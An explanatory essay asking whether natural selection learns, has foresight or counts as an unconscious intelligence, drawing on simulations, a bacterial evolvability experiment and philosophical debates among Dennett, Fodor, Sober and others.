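Even where cumulative selection acts on a planet, the state that lasts may not be the best for life. Arthur considers what would happen if Daisyworld lost its white daisies. The black ones would keep warming the planet past the temperature at which they grow best, until the heat slowed their reproduction. The temperature would then settle there, and the daisies would survive in a climate too hot for them to thrive.

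## Can evolution learn from the past or prepare for the future?

Daisyworld keeps its temperature steady without any record of earlier temperatures, but learning requires the results of past attempts to change what happens later. Natural selection meets this requirement minimally, since variants that did well in one generation are more common in the next. It would be more impressive if selection also changed which new variants arise, so that populations got better at evolving. Evolution might then prepare lineages for conditions they had never met, and it would look much more like an intelligence.

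### Plants as weather forecasters

An example can illustrate the likeness Erden cites between natural selection and Bayes' rule. A desert plant might make five seeds and then die, with some seeds able to grow only in a wet year and the rest only in a dry one. Type A plants make three wet-year seeds and two dry-year seeds, while type B plants make one wet-year seed and four dry-year seeds. If half the plants are of each type and the next year is wet, each A leaves three offspring and each B leaves one. A's share of the population rises from 50% to 75%.

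Now imagine two weather forecasters whom we trust equally. One gives a 60% chance of a wet year and the other gives 20%. When the year turns out wet, Bayes' rule tells us to multiply our confidence in each forecaster by the probability they gave to what happened, and then to rescale so that the total is 100%. For the first forecaster, this gives

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

and the second is left with 25%. If the following year is dry, the shares of the plants and our confidence in the forecasters both move to 60% and 40%.

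In this example, the weather is the evidence, and the way a plant divides its seeds corresponds to a forecast. A plant's fitness is five times the probability its forecast gave to that year's weather, and the five cancels when we calculate shares. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) makes the same connection in general terms, treating each type as a model that predicts some environments better than others.

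After ten years, six of them wet, A makes up about 98% of the population. The order of the wet and dry years makes no difference, so the shares work like a tally of past weather. If nine years in ten are wet, though, the best plant would have four wet-year seeds and one dry-year seed, and selection can't favour that plant until it arises by mutation.

According to *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026), the match with Bayes' rule is exact only in infinitely large populations without mutation. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* extends the match by comparing mutation to a step in tracking a moving object. Between two radar readings of a ship, for instance, a navigator has to spread their belief over the places the ship could have reached. However, the navigator uses knowledge of how ships move, whereas mutations occur regardless of how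 the environment is changing.

Selection also differs from Bayesian inference in that it can be frequency-dependent, meaning that a trait's fitness depends on how common the trait is. In Gardner's population, every animal's fitness fell as selfishness spread, whereas a forecast doesn't become less accurate because more people believe it. For this reason, Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the equation for selection. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) similarly describes it as an especially simple case of that equation.

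A process can fit Bayes' rule without inferring anything, because the rule describes how shares change among any quantities that grow in proportion to their size. For example, if two savings accounts hold £100 each, and one triples while the other earns nothing, their shares of the total follow the rule as they go from 50% each to 75% and 25%. Campbell (2016), by contrast, argues in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* that any process involving a Bayesian update is Bayesian inference, so natural selection is too. Frank's *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) concludes that the analogy, as it then stood, was "little more than a match of labels". Plants whose seed production depends on rain are a better case for inference than the accounts, because their shares carry information about the weather. That information comes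 from the link between seeds and rain, which the equation alone doesn't guarantee.

### What two theorems prove

Computer scientists have connected selection with learning more precisely. *Algorithms, games and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) proves that when selection is weak, the standard equations for sexual populations are the same as those of a repeated game. Each gene is a player, its alleles are its moves, and every player receives the same payoff, the fitness of the organism. The players follow the multiplicative weights algorithm, a method for choosing among options when nobody knows in advance which is best. It multiplies the weight of each option by 1 + s × payoff, where s is a small number, and then rescales the weights. If s is 0.1 and one allele has a payoff of 1 while its rival has 0, a share of 10% becomes 10.9%, just as it did for the variant with a 10%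 advantage.

The algorithm balances past payoffs against entropy, which here measures the variety of alleles. The researchers suggested that this might help explain why populations stay diverse. But the theorem doesn't imply that the genes reach the best combination. In the earlier population where AB and ab were twice as fit as Ab and aB, each allele had a 50% share and the same average payoff as its rival, so the algorithm would not have changed the shares. Frank notes that interactions between parts cause the same kind of difficulty in machine learning, because they make it hard to tell how much each part contributed to a success, although the results are usually good enough.

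Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2007) asks how much a population could learn in a reasonable time. In his model, a genome determines how an organism responds to each combination of conditions, and each combination has a best response. In each generation, selection acts on a limited number of mutants according to how often they give the best response. Valiant proved that if populations can reliably evolve a kind of response this way, without the number of generations growing too fast as the problem gets larger, then an algorithm can learn it from examples.

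The reverse is not true. Suppose the best response depends on whether an odd number of certain conditions hold, and all combinations of conditions are equally common. A genome that includes just one wrong condition then responds correctly exactly half the time, no better than chance. An algorithm that examines individual cases can still work out the rule, but selection depends only on overall scores, which are no higher for a genome that is nearly right than for one that is mostly wrong. Evolution in this model is therefore a restricted form of learning. The model also assumes that the best responses stay the same while the population evolves.

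### How a network of genes could learn

Neither theorem explains how selection could improve the supply of new variants. Watson, Mills and colleagues acknowledge in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) that natural selection is conventionally thought to be unable to produce adaptations for an environment the population has not encountered.

Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, think learning theory may explain how evolution could prepare for the future without information from it. A person who has learned to read can read new sentences because they share patterns with old ones. If new environments also share patterns with past ones, selection might shape organisms so that their new variants tend to fit those patterns.

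The argument depends on which traits vary together. In the World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), Watson gives the example of limb length. If each of an animal's legs varies independently, becoming taller takes several mutations, and an animal with only one longer leg may be worse off. If a single mutation lengthens all the legs, that mutation can be an advantage by itself.

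Genes that regulate one another can produce such links. Suppose two genes have activities g₁ and g₂, and each also affects the trait that the other controls, with strength b:

first trait = g₁ + b × g₂

second trait = g₂ + b × g₁

Suppose both activities are 1 and selection favours larger values of both traits. Without a link, each trait is 1. A mutation that sets the link, b, to 0.1 raises both traits to 1.1, so it spreads because it is useful immediately. It also changes the effects of later mutations. A mutation that raises the first activity, g₁, from 1 to 2 now also raises the second trait by 0.1. If selection had instead favoured a high first trait and a low second trait, with activities of 1 and −1, a negative link would have spread for the same reason.

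Selection strengthens positive links between traits that it favours together. Neural networks can learn by a similar rule, which *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* summarises as "fire together wire together". *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (Watson, Wagner and colleagues, 2014) reports simulations in which evolved gene networks could store several body forms that selection had favoured in the past. The networks could also produce a complete adult form from a partial or damaged embryonic pattern.

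Some ants may be a natural example. In the laboratory, researchers induced several species of *Pheidole* to produce very large "supersoldiers", which these species don't normally make and may not have made for 45 to 60 million years. Mutations usually damage unused genetic instructions, so parts of this developmental programme may have survived because the ants needed them for something else. If so, the ants kept the ability to make supersoldiers without being selected for it.

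### The same puzzle 1,600 times

Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, simulated a network of this kind to test whether it could improve evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation. Each simulated organism had 100 traits, shown as the pixels of a 10-by-10 picture, with one colour for positive traits and another for negative ones. Fitness depended on whether each pair of neighbouring pixels matched or differed as in a target picture of concentric squares. Of about 10³⁰ possible pictures, only the target and the same picture with its colours swapped satisfied every pair.

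Finding them was hard because a population could get stuck on a low hill in Wright's landscape. One patch of the picture might match the target while the next matched its negative. The pixels within each patch then fitted together, but those along the boundary did not, and fixing the boundary meant changing many pixels at once.

The genome had two parts. One set the starting value of each trait, and the other set the strength of the links between traits, as b did in the example with two genes. The links began at zero. The organism then developed in ten steps according to the formula

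P(next) = P + tanh(B × P) − 0.2 × P

where P is the list of trait values, B is the table of links, and tanh is a function that limits how strong the combined effect of the links can be.

In each generation, one random starting value changed slightly, and the population kept the change only if it raised fitness. After 5,000 generations, the links changed by a small amount, again only in directions that raised fitness at that moment. The researchers then gave the traits new random starting values but kept the links, to represent a period in which the traits drifted without selection. They repeated this episode 1,600 times.

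As a control, the researchers simulated organisms without links, so that each gene affected only one trait. These populations were no better at the end than at the beginning, and none of 1,000 attempts found the target or its negative, whereas all 1,000 attempts with highly evolved links succeeded. The organisms with links had become better at evolving rather than fitter from the start, since their fitness at the beginning of an episode was about the same in early and late episodes.

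After the first episode, the links reflected the one flawed picture the population had found. In the second episode, the population found a different flawed picture. Links that suited both pictures became stronger, while links that suited only one became weaker. The errors differed from picture to picture, so over many episodes they largely cancelled out, leaving the relationships that the pictures shared. Eventually the network also gained suitable links between distant pixels, although the fitness rule never compared those pixels directly.

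This changed the fitness landscape for mutations. Some mutations that would have lowered fitness without links now raised it, because the network adjusted other traits to match. The population could therefore reach high peaks without crossing a valley of lower fitness, and without the chance that Wright thought necessary. Selection never favored a link because it would help later generations evolve.

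The target picture was easy in one respect, because an organism could satisfy every pair of neighbours. In a second set of simulations, the researchers used 40 traits and decided at random whether each pair should match or differ, so no organism could satisfy all the pairs. They ran 4,000 episodes on each of 30 such landscapes. Evolved links again improved the results, mainly by helping populations reach good peaks more reliably. Populations without links sometimes found the best peaks too.

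According to Kounios and colleagues, the improvement depends on the landscape's peaks having something in common. If the landscape is too irregular for that, the network has nothing to learn. The links also have to change slowly, because if they change too much in one episode, the network fits a single poor solution and keeps reproducing it. The good pictures were new to the population, but the same fitness rule made them good in all 1,600 episodes. The simulation shows that selection for immediate advantage can improve evolvability, but not how often it has done so in nature.

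### Bacteria that had to keep changing

Wagner (2022) pointed out that there was still little experimental evidence that evolvability itself adapts. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) then reported a three-year experiment in which lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* survived only if they could keep switching between two states.

In one state, the cells make large amounts of cellulose and form a mat on the surface of still broth, where there is plenty of oxygen. Mutants that don't make cellulose can then invade the mat without using resources to build it. When these mutants grow alone, they use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours new mutants that can form a mat again. Selection inside a vial therefore tends to favour the state that the lineage is not in.

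The researchers set up four groups, each with eight lineages descended from a single type of mat-forming cell. They gave mat-formers six days in a vial to produce a mutant of the other kind, and the other kind three days to produce a mat-former. At the end of each period, they spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of the required type. If they found any, they used a single colony to start the next vial, so every switch needed a new mutation. If they found none, they declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage from the same group.

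In two of the groups, the successful lineages had lost the use of a DNA-repair gene, and mutation rates rose 300-fold and 350-fold across the genome. A third group died out at its 48th switch. In the fourth, which went through 80 switches, mutation became much more frequent in one gene but not in the genome as a whole.

At first, mutations in many different genes caused the switches in this fourth group. The researchers identified 548 mutations in 84 genes. But one regulatory gene came to account for 306 of the group's 520 successful switches, and a change in the number of copies of a seven-letter stretch of DNA, GGTGCCC, caused 186 of those.

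Cells read the letters of a gene in groups of three. An extra copy of the seven-letter sequence shifts all the later groups, which disables the gene, and the cell starts to make cellulose. Losing the copy restores the gene and stops cellulose production. Repeated sequences make copying errors more likely, because the two strands of DNA can separate and rejoin one repeat out of place. A mutation that caused one switch therefore made the reverse switch easier.

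Cells that inherited the first extra copy were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells that had inherited any other mutation. Once this mechanism was in use, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per switch. With five extra copies, the gene mutated in this way more than 10,000 times as often as it did in the original bacteria.

The mechanism took a long time to evolve. Before it spread, the gene and the DNA next to it had accumulated 24 mutations, each of which had caused a switch. Some damaged the gene's function, and others compensated by increasing its activity, which by the end was 30 times its original level. More active genes are more prone to such copying errors, so mutations that were useful for the current switch also made the first duplication more likely. Wagner had argued that evolvability can increase in this way, through direct selection for immediately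 useful features.

The researchers checked that the change was local. They attached an antibiotic-resistance gene that worked only after a shift in the reading frame, which let them count shifts by counting resistant cells. When they put the same test sequence elsewhere in the genome, they found no significant increase in the rate of shifts. This is evidence against a general fault in copying DNA.

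A second experiment gave the clearest evidence of selection between lineages. The researchers started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy of the sequence, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and some by gaining more. Both solutions worked equally well that day, but every lineage that had lost the copy failed to switch back the next day and died out. Descendants of the lineages that had gained copies replaced them. After ten switches, the surviving lineages averaged eight extra copies, and some had as many as 16.

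Switching early probably also gave cells more time to adapt in other ways. In the main experiment, 21% of the six-day switches that used the repeated sequence came with another mutation, compared with 6% of the others. Some of these mutations were useful, and two of them together raised the fitness of mat-forming cells by about 40%.

The repeated sequence evolved in only one of four groups, so the experiment shows that selection can produce such a mechanism, not that it usually does. The mechanism also needed two states that mutations in the same gene could produce and reverse. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* describes earlier attempts that failed because no one could find suitable selection pressures. For example, a bacterium that becomes resistant to an antibiotic through a change in one gene tends to become sensitive again through a change in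 a different gene, so no single gene becomes a switch.

Barnett and colleagues call their laboratory conditions "contrived" and expect such strict selection between lineages to be rare in nature. Their best natural example is disease-causing bacteria, which a host's immune system attacks repeatedly. Only a few cells may survive each attack or reach the next host. Many of these bacteria have highly mutable repeats, much like the one that evolved in the laboratory, in genes that affect how the bacteria interact with their surroundings.

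### Does this amount to foresight?

The Max Planck Society announced the experiment under the title *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), which suggests that evolution can prepare for the future. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* went further and claimed that the results challenge the view that evolution operates without foresight. The researchers were more careful in their paper, which calls natural selection a blind process, and in Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025), where Rainey speaks only of mechanisms that "seem to confer evolutionary foresight".

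The bacteria could not detect that a switch was coming. Suppose that a repeated DNA sequence makes one cell in a thousand change state in each generation. If the researchers select for the other state next, those cells keep the lineage alive. If the researchers keep selecting for the same state, those cells are a small loss in every generation, and they keep appearing until selection removes the repeats. The sequence produces both kinds of cell whatever is about to happen, unlike a cat chasing a mouse, which can change direction when the mouse does.

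All prediction arguably relies on the past. A weather forecaster has no access to tomorrow either, and Kounios and colleagues rightly say that learning systems don't "see the future" but find regularities that last. So if foresight only means using past regularities in a way that suits the future, the bacterial lineage had some. But it had no way to compare possible futures before acting. The lineages that had lost the extra copy were just as successful as their rivals until they died out, so selection could favor the rivals only through those deaths.

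Organisms can do better than this. In simulations, *How to fit in* found that evolved cells could respond suitably to combinations of conditions that none of their ancestors had met. Unlike the repeated sequence, these cells use signs from their present surroundings. But the ability belongs to the cells. Selection produced it by favouring cells that had responded well in the past, so it isn't evidence that selection has foresight.

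### What has to stay the same?

Learning of this kind doesn't require evolution to have a fixed goal, but it does require something in the environment to stay the same or recur. In the simulation, the rule for scoring pictures stayed the same, as does the best response to each set of conditions in Valiant's model. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021) models organisms that inherit a record of which states their ancestors were in and tend to repeat those states. Since only successful lines leave descendants, the record is biased towards states that worked, and the organisms adapt faster than they would by random changes alone. But the model assumes that the chance of each kind of environment never changes.

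Populations in different environments would therefore learn different things. Foxes and rabbits might each become better at producing faster offspring, which would speed up their conflict without giving them a common aim. A population could also learn something that later harms it. If the scoring rule in the simulation had changed after episode 1,600, the network would have kept producing variants suited to the old rule.

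The bacterial experiment did have a fixed goal, but the researchers set and enforced it. A lineage had to survive every round, whichever state they required. They decided what counted as failure, removed the lineages that failed and copied the ones that succeeded. Unlike the clades in Doolittle's argument, these lineages could reproduce, so selection could improve their ability to switch states over many rounds.

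Selection among the cells in a vial didn't always serve this goal. Late in the experiment, mutations that destroyed the machinery for making cellulose still spread, because they worked as well as any others for the current switch. The lineages that carried them couldn't switch back and died out. In an infection, the host's immune system can do what the researchers did, repeatedly eliminating bacteria that fail to change. This makes the survivors' descendants better at evolving, although the immune system evolved because it helps hosts get rid of bacteria.

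## Can evolution be called an intelligence without consciousness?

Evolution learns only in a limited way and can't foresee anything, but people call many things intelligent that do little better. Whether evolution counts as intelligent depends on whether intelligence requires consciousness, whether it requires a goal, and whether it has to belong to a single thing, such as an animal or a machine. These are separate questions, though people often assume that answering one settles the others. A chess program selects moves that help it win whether or not it feels anything, a person lying awake at night can be conscious without pursuing a goal, and a swarm of bees chooses a home with no bee in charge.

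### What different definitions require

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) use what experts' definitions of intelligence have in common to define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their "agent" can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. Under their definition, consciousness matters only if it affects performance, and the agent's inner workings don't matter. Evolution's lack of a mind or a centre therefore doesn't rule it out as an intelligence.

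They turn the definition into a score:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Suppose there are only three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others scores 0.5, while a generalist that earns 0.7 in all three scores 0.61.

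Evolution seems to do well in a wide range of environments, since living things have adapted to hot springs, deserts and the deep sea. But nobody can calculate V without first deciding what earns a reward. In Gardner's population, selfish animals spread while the average number of offspring fell, so evolution did badly if the reward is the number of offspring but very well if it is the share of selfish animals. The definition gives us no way to decide which of these was the goal, so it can't show that evolution has one.

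Someone could choose survival as the reward. Legg and Hutter mention this possibility when discussing animal intelligence, and say that bacteria might then be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Legg and Hutter also distinguish intelligence from success. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. But the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A player who isn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no and live, by what Legg and Hutter call "dumb luck". The bacterial lineages that gained extra copies of a DNA sequence were lucky in a similar way, since the copies gave them no advantage until the next day. Over many rounds, however, selection produced lineages that could switch reliably.

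Other definitions focus on problem-solving. The psychologist Walter Bingham defined intelligence as the ability of an organism to solve new problems. If we drop the words "of an organism", evolution qualifies, because Ayala's bacteria overcame an antibiotic. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) proposes measuring intelligence by counting failures. It pictures natural selection as a test that individuals of a species take one at a time, with their survival at stake. The fewer individuals fail before one succeeds, the more intelligent the species. Ayala's bacteria would score very badly, with about 100 million failures for each success.

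Legg and Hutter likewise say that trying a vast number of solutions may not take much intelligence. But selection is much better than pure guessing when it can keep partial successes, as in Arthur's example of the lock whose correct letters stay in place. On these definitions, evolution does solve problems, though slowly and wastefully.

Evolution also meets, at least minimally, the psychologist Walter Dearborn's definition of intelligence as the capacity to learn or profit by experience. Erden sets a higher standard, suggesting that learning may by definition involve adding new knowledge to old without destroying it. Evolution meets this standard in some cases but not others. Some *Pheidole* ants kept the ability to make supersoldiers for millions of years without using it, while the rails on Aldabra lost the ability to fly.

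Stricter definitions exclude evolution. A statement by 52 experts, which Legg and Hutter quote, defines intelligence as including reasoning, planning and abstract thought. The psychologist James Drever required that an individual be aware, "however dimly", of how its behaviour relates to an objective. Under his definition, intelligence requires consciousness, a goal and a single individual that has both. People who call evolution an unconscious intelligence have to reject Drever's definition, which is reasonable enough, but they still need evidence that evolution has a goal.

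### Reasons that nobody has

Dennett thought that we could describe evolution in mental terms without believing that it has a mind. His view depends on three ways of predicting what something will do. With a chess computer, we could take the physical stance and calculate what every electrical signal will do, or take the design stance and assume that the program works as its makers intended. We could also take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a player that wants to win and asking what a sensible player would do. The intentional stance is often the only practical one, and we can use it without believing that the computer has a mind.

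Dennett took the same approach to natural selection, which he called Mother Nature. Suppose a fox comes near a plover's nest, and the plover drags one wing as if it were broken, leading the fox away from the chicks. The plover has a good reason to do this, but neither it nor its ancestors need ever have understood that reason. In a passage quoted by the blog New Savanna (2015), Dennett asks who did recognise the reason for a bird's behaviour, if the bird and its ancestors didn't. He answers "Mother Nature herself", then adds, "That is to say: nobody." He called such reasons free-floating rationales.

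In another passage on New Savanna, Dennett calls natural selection an "automatic reason finder". He explains that it has no mind and no reasons of its own, yet can improve designs over many generations. He calls this "competence without comprehension".

This comes close to calling evolution an intelligence without consciousness, but it doesn't give evolution a single goal. Dennett found reasons everywhere in nature, and they often conflict. The plover has a reason to mislead the fox, for example, but the fox would do better not to be fooled. If evolution is the source of both reasons, it doesn't favor either animal.

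The blog's author objects that free-floating rationales are redundant. Once we know how plovers and foxes behave and which chicks survive, adding a reason that nobody has doesn't help us predict anything. This seems too harsh, because asking what a strange behaviour is good for often helps biologists work out where to look. But the question can be useful even if nobody has the reason.

The philosopher Christopher von Bülow makes a more specific objection in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (2014). The intentional stance uses both desires and beliefs, but Mother Nature's beliefs explain nothing. We need beliefs to explain why a thirsty man walks to an empty fridge, since he wants milk and wrongly thinks there is some inside. Natural selection depends on how many descendants each variant actually leaves, so there is nothing for a false belief to explain. When the climate changes, selection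 immediately starts to favour different variants, provided that suitable ones exist. If a species adapted to the old climate acts as if it believed that climate would last, the mistake, if it is one, belongs to the organisms and not to selection.

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan points out that because Dennett treats the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance, his view always leaves some freedom in how we interpret nature's purposes. If so, "evolution aims at survival" may be only one of several descriptions that fit the facts. That would be a weak basis for saying evolution has had the same goal for billions of years.

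### Flies, black dots and Granny's zinnias

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that talk of Mother Nature hid a flaw in the theory of natural selection itself. His main example in *Against Darwinism* is a frog that snaps at flies. Where the frog lives, nearly all the small black dots in the air are flies, so a frog that snaps at flies and one that snaps at black dots eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. Did selection favour snapping at flies or snapping at dots?

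A breeder's choices don't raise this problem. Fodor imagines Granny, who grows zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that sell best happen to have the most elaborate roots, but Granny is selecting for price, because she has price in mind. If buyers began to prefer zinnias with short roots, she would grow those instead.

Fodor's argument runs as follows:

1. To explain why a trait is common, the theory has to say that selection favoured that trait, and not another that always came with it.
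2. Which trait selection favoured depends on what would happen if the two came apart, for example if most black dots were pellets.
3. Only a mind with one trait in view, or general laws about which traits win, could settle what would happen.
4. Natural selection has no mind.
5. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on the rest of the animal and on its surroundings. Being green, for instance, is good camouflage only against a green background.

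He concludes that natural selection can't explain which traits organisms have.

Fodor separates intelligence from consciousness. He says God might be stupid and Granny might be a robot with no conscious states, but each could still select with a goal. He also asks why people talk about Mother Nature but not about a "Granny Gravity" who likes falling objects to accelerate at 32 feet per second per second. Darwin had defended his metaphor by comparing it with gravity, but Fodor uses the comparison to suggest that the metaphor explains nothing.

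The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that causes can settle which of two linked traits was selected for, which Fodor thought only minds or laws could do. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so the two traits spread together. But there was selection for pumping, because pumping helped animals survive and reproduce and thumping didn't. Biologists could test this by muffling the noise in some animals and stopping the pumping in others. On Sober's definition, there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully, so no mind has to choose between the traits.

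Sober illustrates this with a toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. The toy has discs inside, with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. Shaking it leaves the green balls at the bottom and the red ones at the top. The green balls are also the only small ones, but the toy sorts by size, because the holes stop balls that are too large, whatever their colour.

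He also rejects the claim that there can't be laws because so much depends on circumstances. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and all the stars, but there are still laws of gravity. Fisher's work on sex ratios is a biological example, since we can use it to work out whether selection would favour males or females even in populations that have never existed.

Some pairs of traits are harder to separate. Fodor asked whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. In a letter to the London Review of Books, the philosopher Tim Lewens imagines dyeing the bears green. They would do worse, but the test wouldn't separate the two traits, because a polar bear matches the snow by being white. Lewens sees no problem with saying selection favoured both.

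Natural selection has no instructions like those given to a tailor. A tailor told to make a coat match the background would switch to brown cloth when the snow melted, while one told to make it white would not. If the snow melts, brown bears may spread, but only if some bears are already brown or a mutation makes them so.

Sober's reply to Fodor is convincing, but it doesn't help people who think evolution has a goal. He admits that he chose to describe "the name of the game" in the toy as reaching the bottom, and could equally have said it was staying at the top. In natural selection, he says, the name of the game is clear, since selection favours traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. But that is a rule about which variants spread. The toy also sorts balls by a fixed rule, and nobody would say that the toy has the goal of getting the small balls to the bottom.

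Dennett's reply, *Granny versus mother nature*, concerns where minds come from. Fodor thought that a process without representations couldn't explain how creatures came to have them. For Dennett, the chief beauty of Darwin's theory is that it explains how meaning can arise by small steps from things that have none. He doesn't claim that selection represents anything, so he and Fodor agree on that point. If intelligence requires a representation of the goal, then on both accounts evolution isn't intelligent, though it produced creatures that are.

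### Is natural selection an agent?

Okasha similarly denies that natural selection is an agent or goal-directed, according to Birch's review, *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*. Birch adds that selection is a process, not a thing.

Okasha's reasons for treating organisms as agents show why. Wilson explains that there are three: an organism's behaviour can be goal-directed, it can be flexible, and the organism has adaptations, which are traits that evolved because they raised fitness. Natural selection produces adaptations but has none itself, because it doesn't reproduce or compete with other versions of itself. Its results vary with the surroundings, but so do the results of Sober's toy if someone changes the balls.

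Unity of purpose wouldn't be enough to make evolution an agent. Birch points out that all the parts of a watch serve one purpose, yet nobody thinks the watch is pursuing a goal. Birch suspects that organisms seem like agents partly because they face something like choices, as when a hungry bird can search one bush or another. Natural selection has no similar moment when it could favour either of two variants, except that chance affects which animals live and breed.

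An evolving population is a better candidate for an intelligence than evolution as a whole, because its mixture of alleles records something about past conditions and affects what the population does next. Selection could then be described as how the population thinks. But there would be as many intelligences as there are populations, and those of foxes and rabbits would work against each other.

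The philosopher Walter Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, argues that describing evolution this way is risky. He defines agential thinking as modelling an entity or process as if it made a choice to achieve a goal. Godfrey-Smith had earlier called such thinking a trap because, though useful in some contexts, it can mislead people about the foundations of evolution and is hard to stop once started. Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith's book gave no examples of biologists who had been misled. Veit tries to provide such examples and argues that the strong psychological pull of agential thinking is itself a reason for caution.

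The cheating bacteria that destroyed their own populations show the risk. Thinking of each cheater as an agent that wants more offspring would have given the right prediction, while someone who imagined that selection wanted the population to survive would have expected the cooperators to win. This supports Okasha's distinction between the products of selection and the process, and suggests that Dennett's way of speaking is safest when applied to one organism's trait at a time.

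### Searching without an objective

Some AI researchers accept that evolution searches but deny that it is searching for anything in particular. In *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, Gregor and Besse (2021) draw on Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who argue that evolution can keep producing new kinds of things because it has no objective. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a programmer chooses an objective, and the algorithm scores candidate solutions against it, keeps the best and mutates them. This usually produces a few similar solutions. Natural evolution has instead produced an enormous variety of organisms that live side by side, partly because each new one creates opportunities for others, as when one bacterium's waste becomes food for another.

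Gregor and Besse show how hard it is to write down an objective that would work as well. Suppose a programmer rewards each simulated predator for reproducing. A predator might then kill its young so that it could reproduce again and collect another reward. Sexual reproduction also makes it unclear what the programmer should reward, since parents don't make copies of themselves. Gregor and Besse prefer to say only that some groups of things propagate and others don't. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that natural selection produced intelligence without optimising any reward.

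An alternative is to set a minimum condition and let everything that meets it reproduce. Jonathan Brant and Stanley tried this with a population of mazes and a population of programs that solve mazes. A maze could reproduce if some program solved it, and a program could reproduce if it solved some maze. Many different mazes and solvers coexisted. Gregor and Besse argue that the system behaved rather like a random walk through solvable mazes and needed stronger selection.

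Natural populations do have stronger selection. In the earlier example of a variant with a 10% advantage, both types meet any reasonable minimum for surviving and reproducing. If only the minimum mattered, their shares would change only by chance, but the variant takes over. "No objective beyond a minimum" therefore better describes how very different ways of life can coexist than how variants compete within one population. But even within one population, what helps a variant win can change as the population changes, so competition doesn't supply a lasting objective.

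Whether such a search can be intelligent depends partly on who sets the problem. *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that the intelligence in a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates selection, lies in choosing the target. If the target comes from Leonardo da Vinci, then Leonardo did the intelligent part, and selection only measured how close each attempt came. By that reasoning, evolution isn't intelligent, because nobody gave it a target.

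This is fair when the target already contains the answer, as a finished picture does. But when a teacher sets a hard problem, we credit the student who solves it. Likewise, the need to resist an antibiotic doesn't specify the mutation that makes resistance possible.

A computer world called Tierra shows more clearly what search can achieve without a target. The biologist Thomas Ray started it with one handwritten program that copied itself, and let the copies mutate. Some descendants became parasites, which used other programs' copying instructions to reproduce. Then programs evolved resistance to the parasites, and later came parasites of the parasites. Ray hadn't set any of these as a goal. But the process eventually petered out.

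Tierra's parasites were ingenious by ordinary standards. The search that produced them had a little intelligence, if intelligence means finding ways to do things. If it means achieving a goal, we first have to say whose goal, because each parasite's success was a failure for its host. People also explore without a definite objective, as when a scientist plays with a new instrument, and we don't think them less intelligent for it. But the scientist can notice that a result is interesting and decide to follow it up, which neither Tierra nor natural selection can do.

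### What a weaker description keeps

Evolution can be described more modestly as "a non-conscious process that finds solutions." This description keeps the most impressive part of the original claim, that blind steps can build eyes and wings, and leaves room for evidence that populations can get better at evolving. It drops the single goal and the implication that evolution plans ahead or looks after what it has produced. Each solution solves a problem for a particular lineage, so a better way for a parasite to enter its host counts as one, even though it harms the host.

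Evolution can be called an "intelligence" if the word means any process that builds on partial successes, and if nobody infers a goal or a mind from it. Most people will infer at least one of these, so the longer description is usually safer.

Even calling evolution "non-conscious" goes beyond what evidence about problem-solving can establish. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had reached a perfect score. Some of the perfect creatures had networks that passed signals only from sensors to motors, while the networks in six of the 13 populations had feedback connections. Albantakis compares one creature of each kind. They performed the task equally well, so they were equally intelligent by that standard, but only the one with feedback had some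 inner parts that affected one another in both directions and formed an integrated whole.

That difference matters in integrated information theory, a disputed theory in which consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. If the theory is right, two creatures could solve a problem equally well but differ in whether they felt anything. Other theories of consciousness use other criteria, and we can't tell from a perfect score with the blocks which theory is right.

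Evolution's lack of a centre doesn't settle whether it feels anything either. A human brain has no single neuron in charge, yet people feel things. But lacking a centre isn't evidence of feeling, since a traffic jam has no centre and presumably feels nothing.

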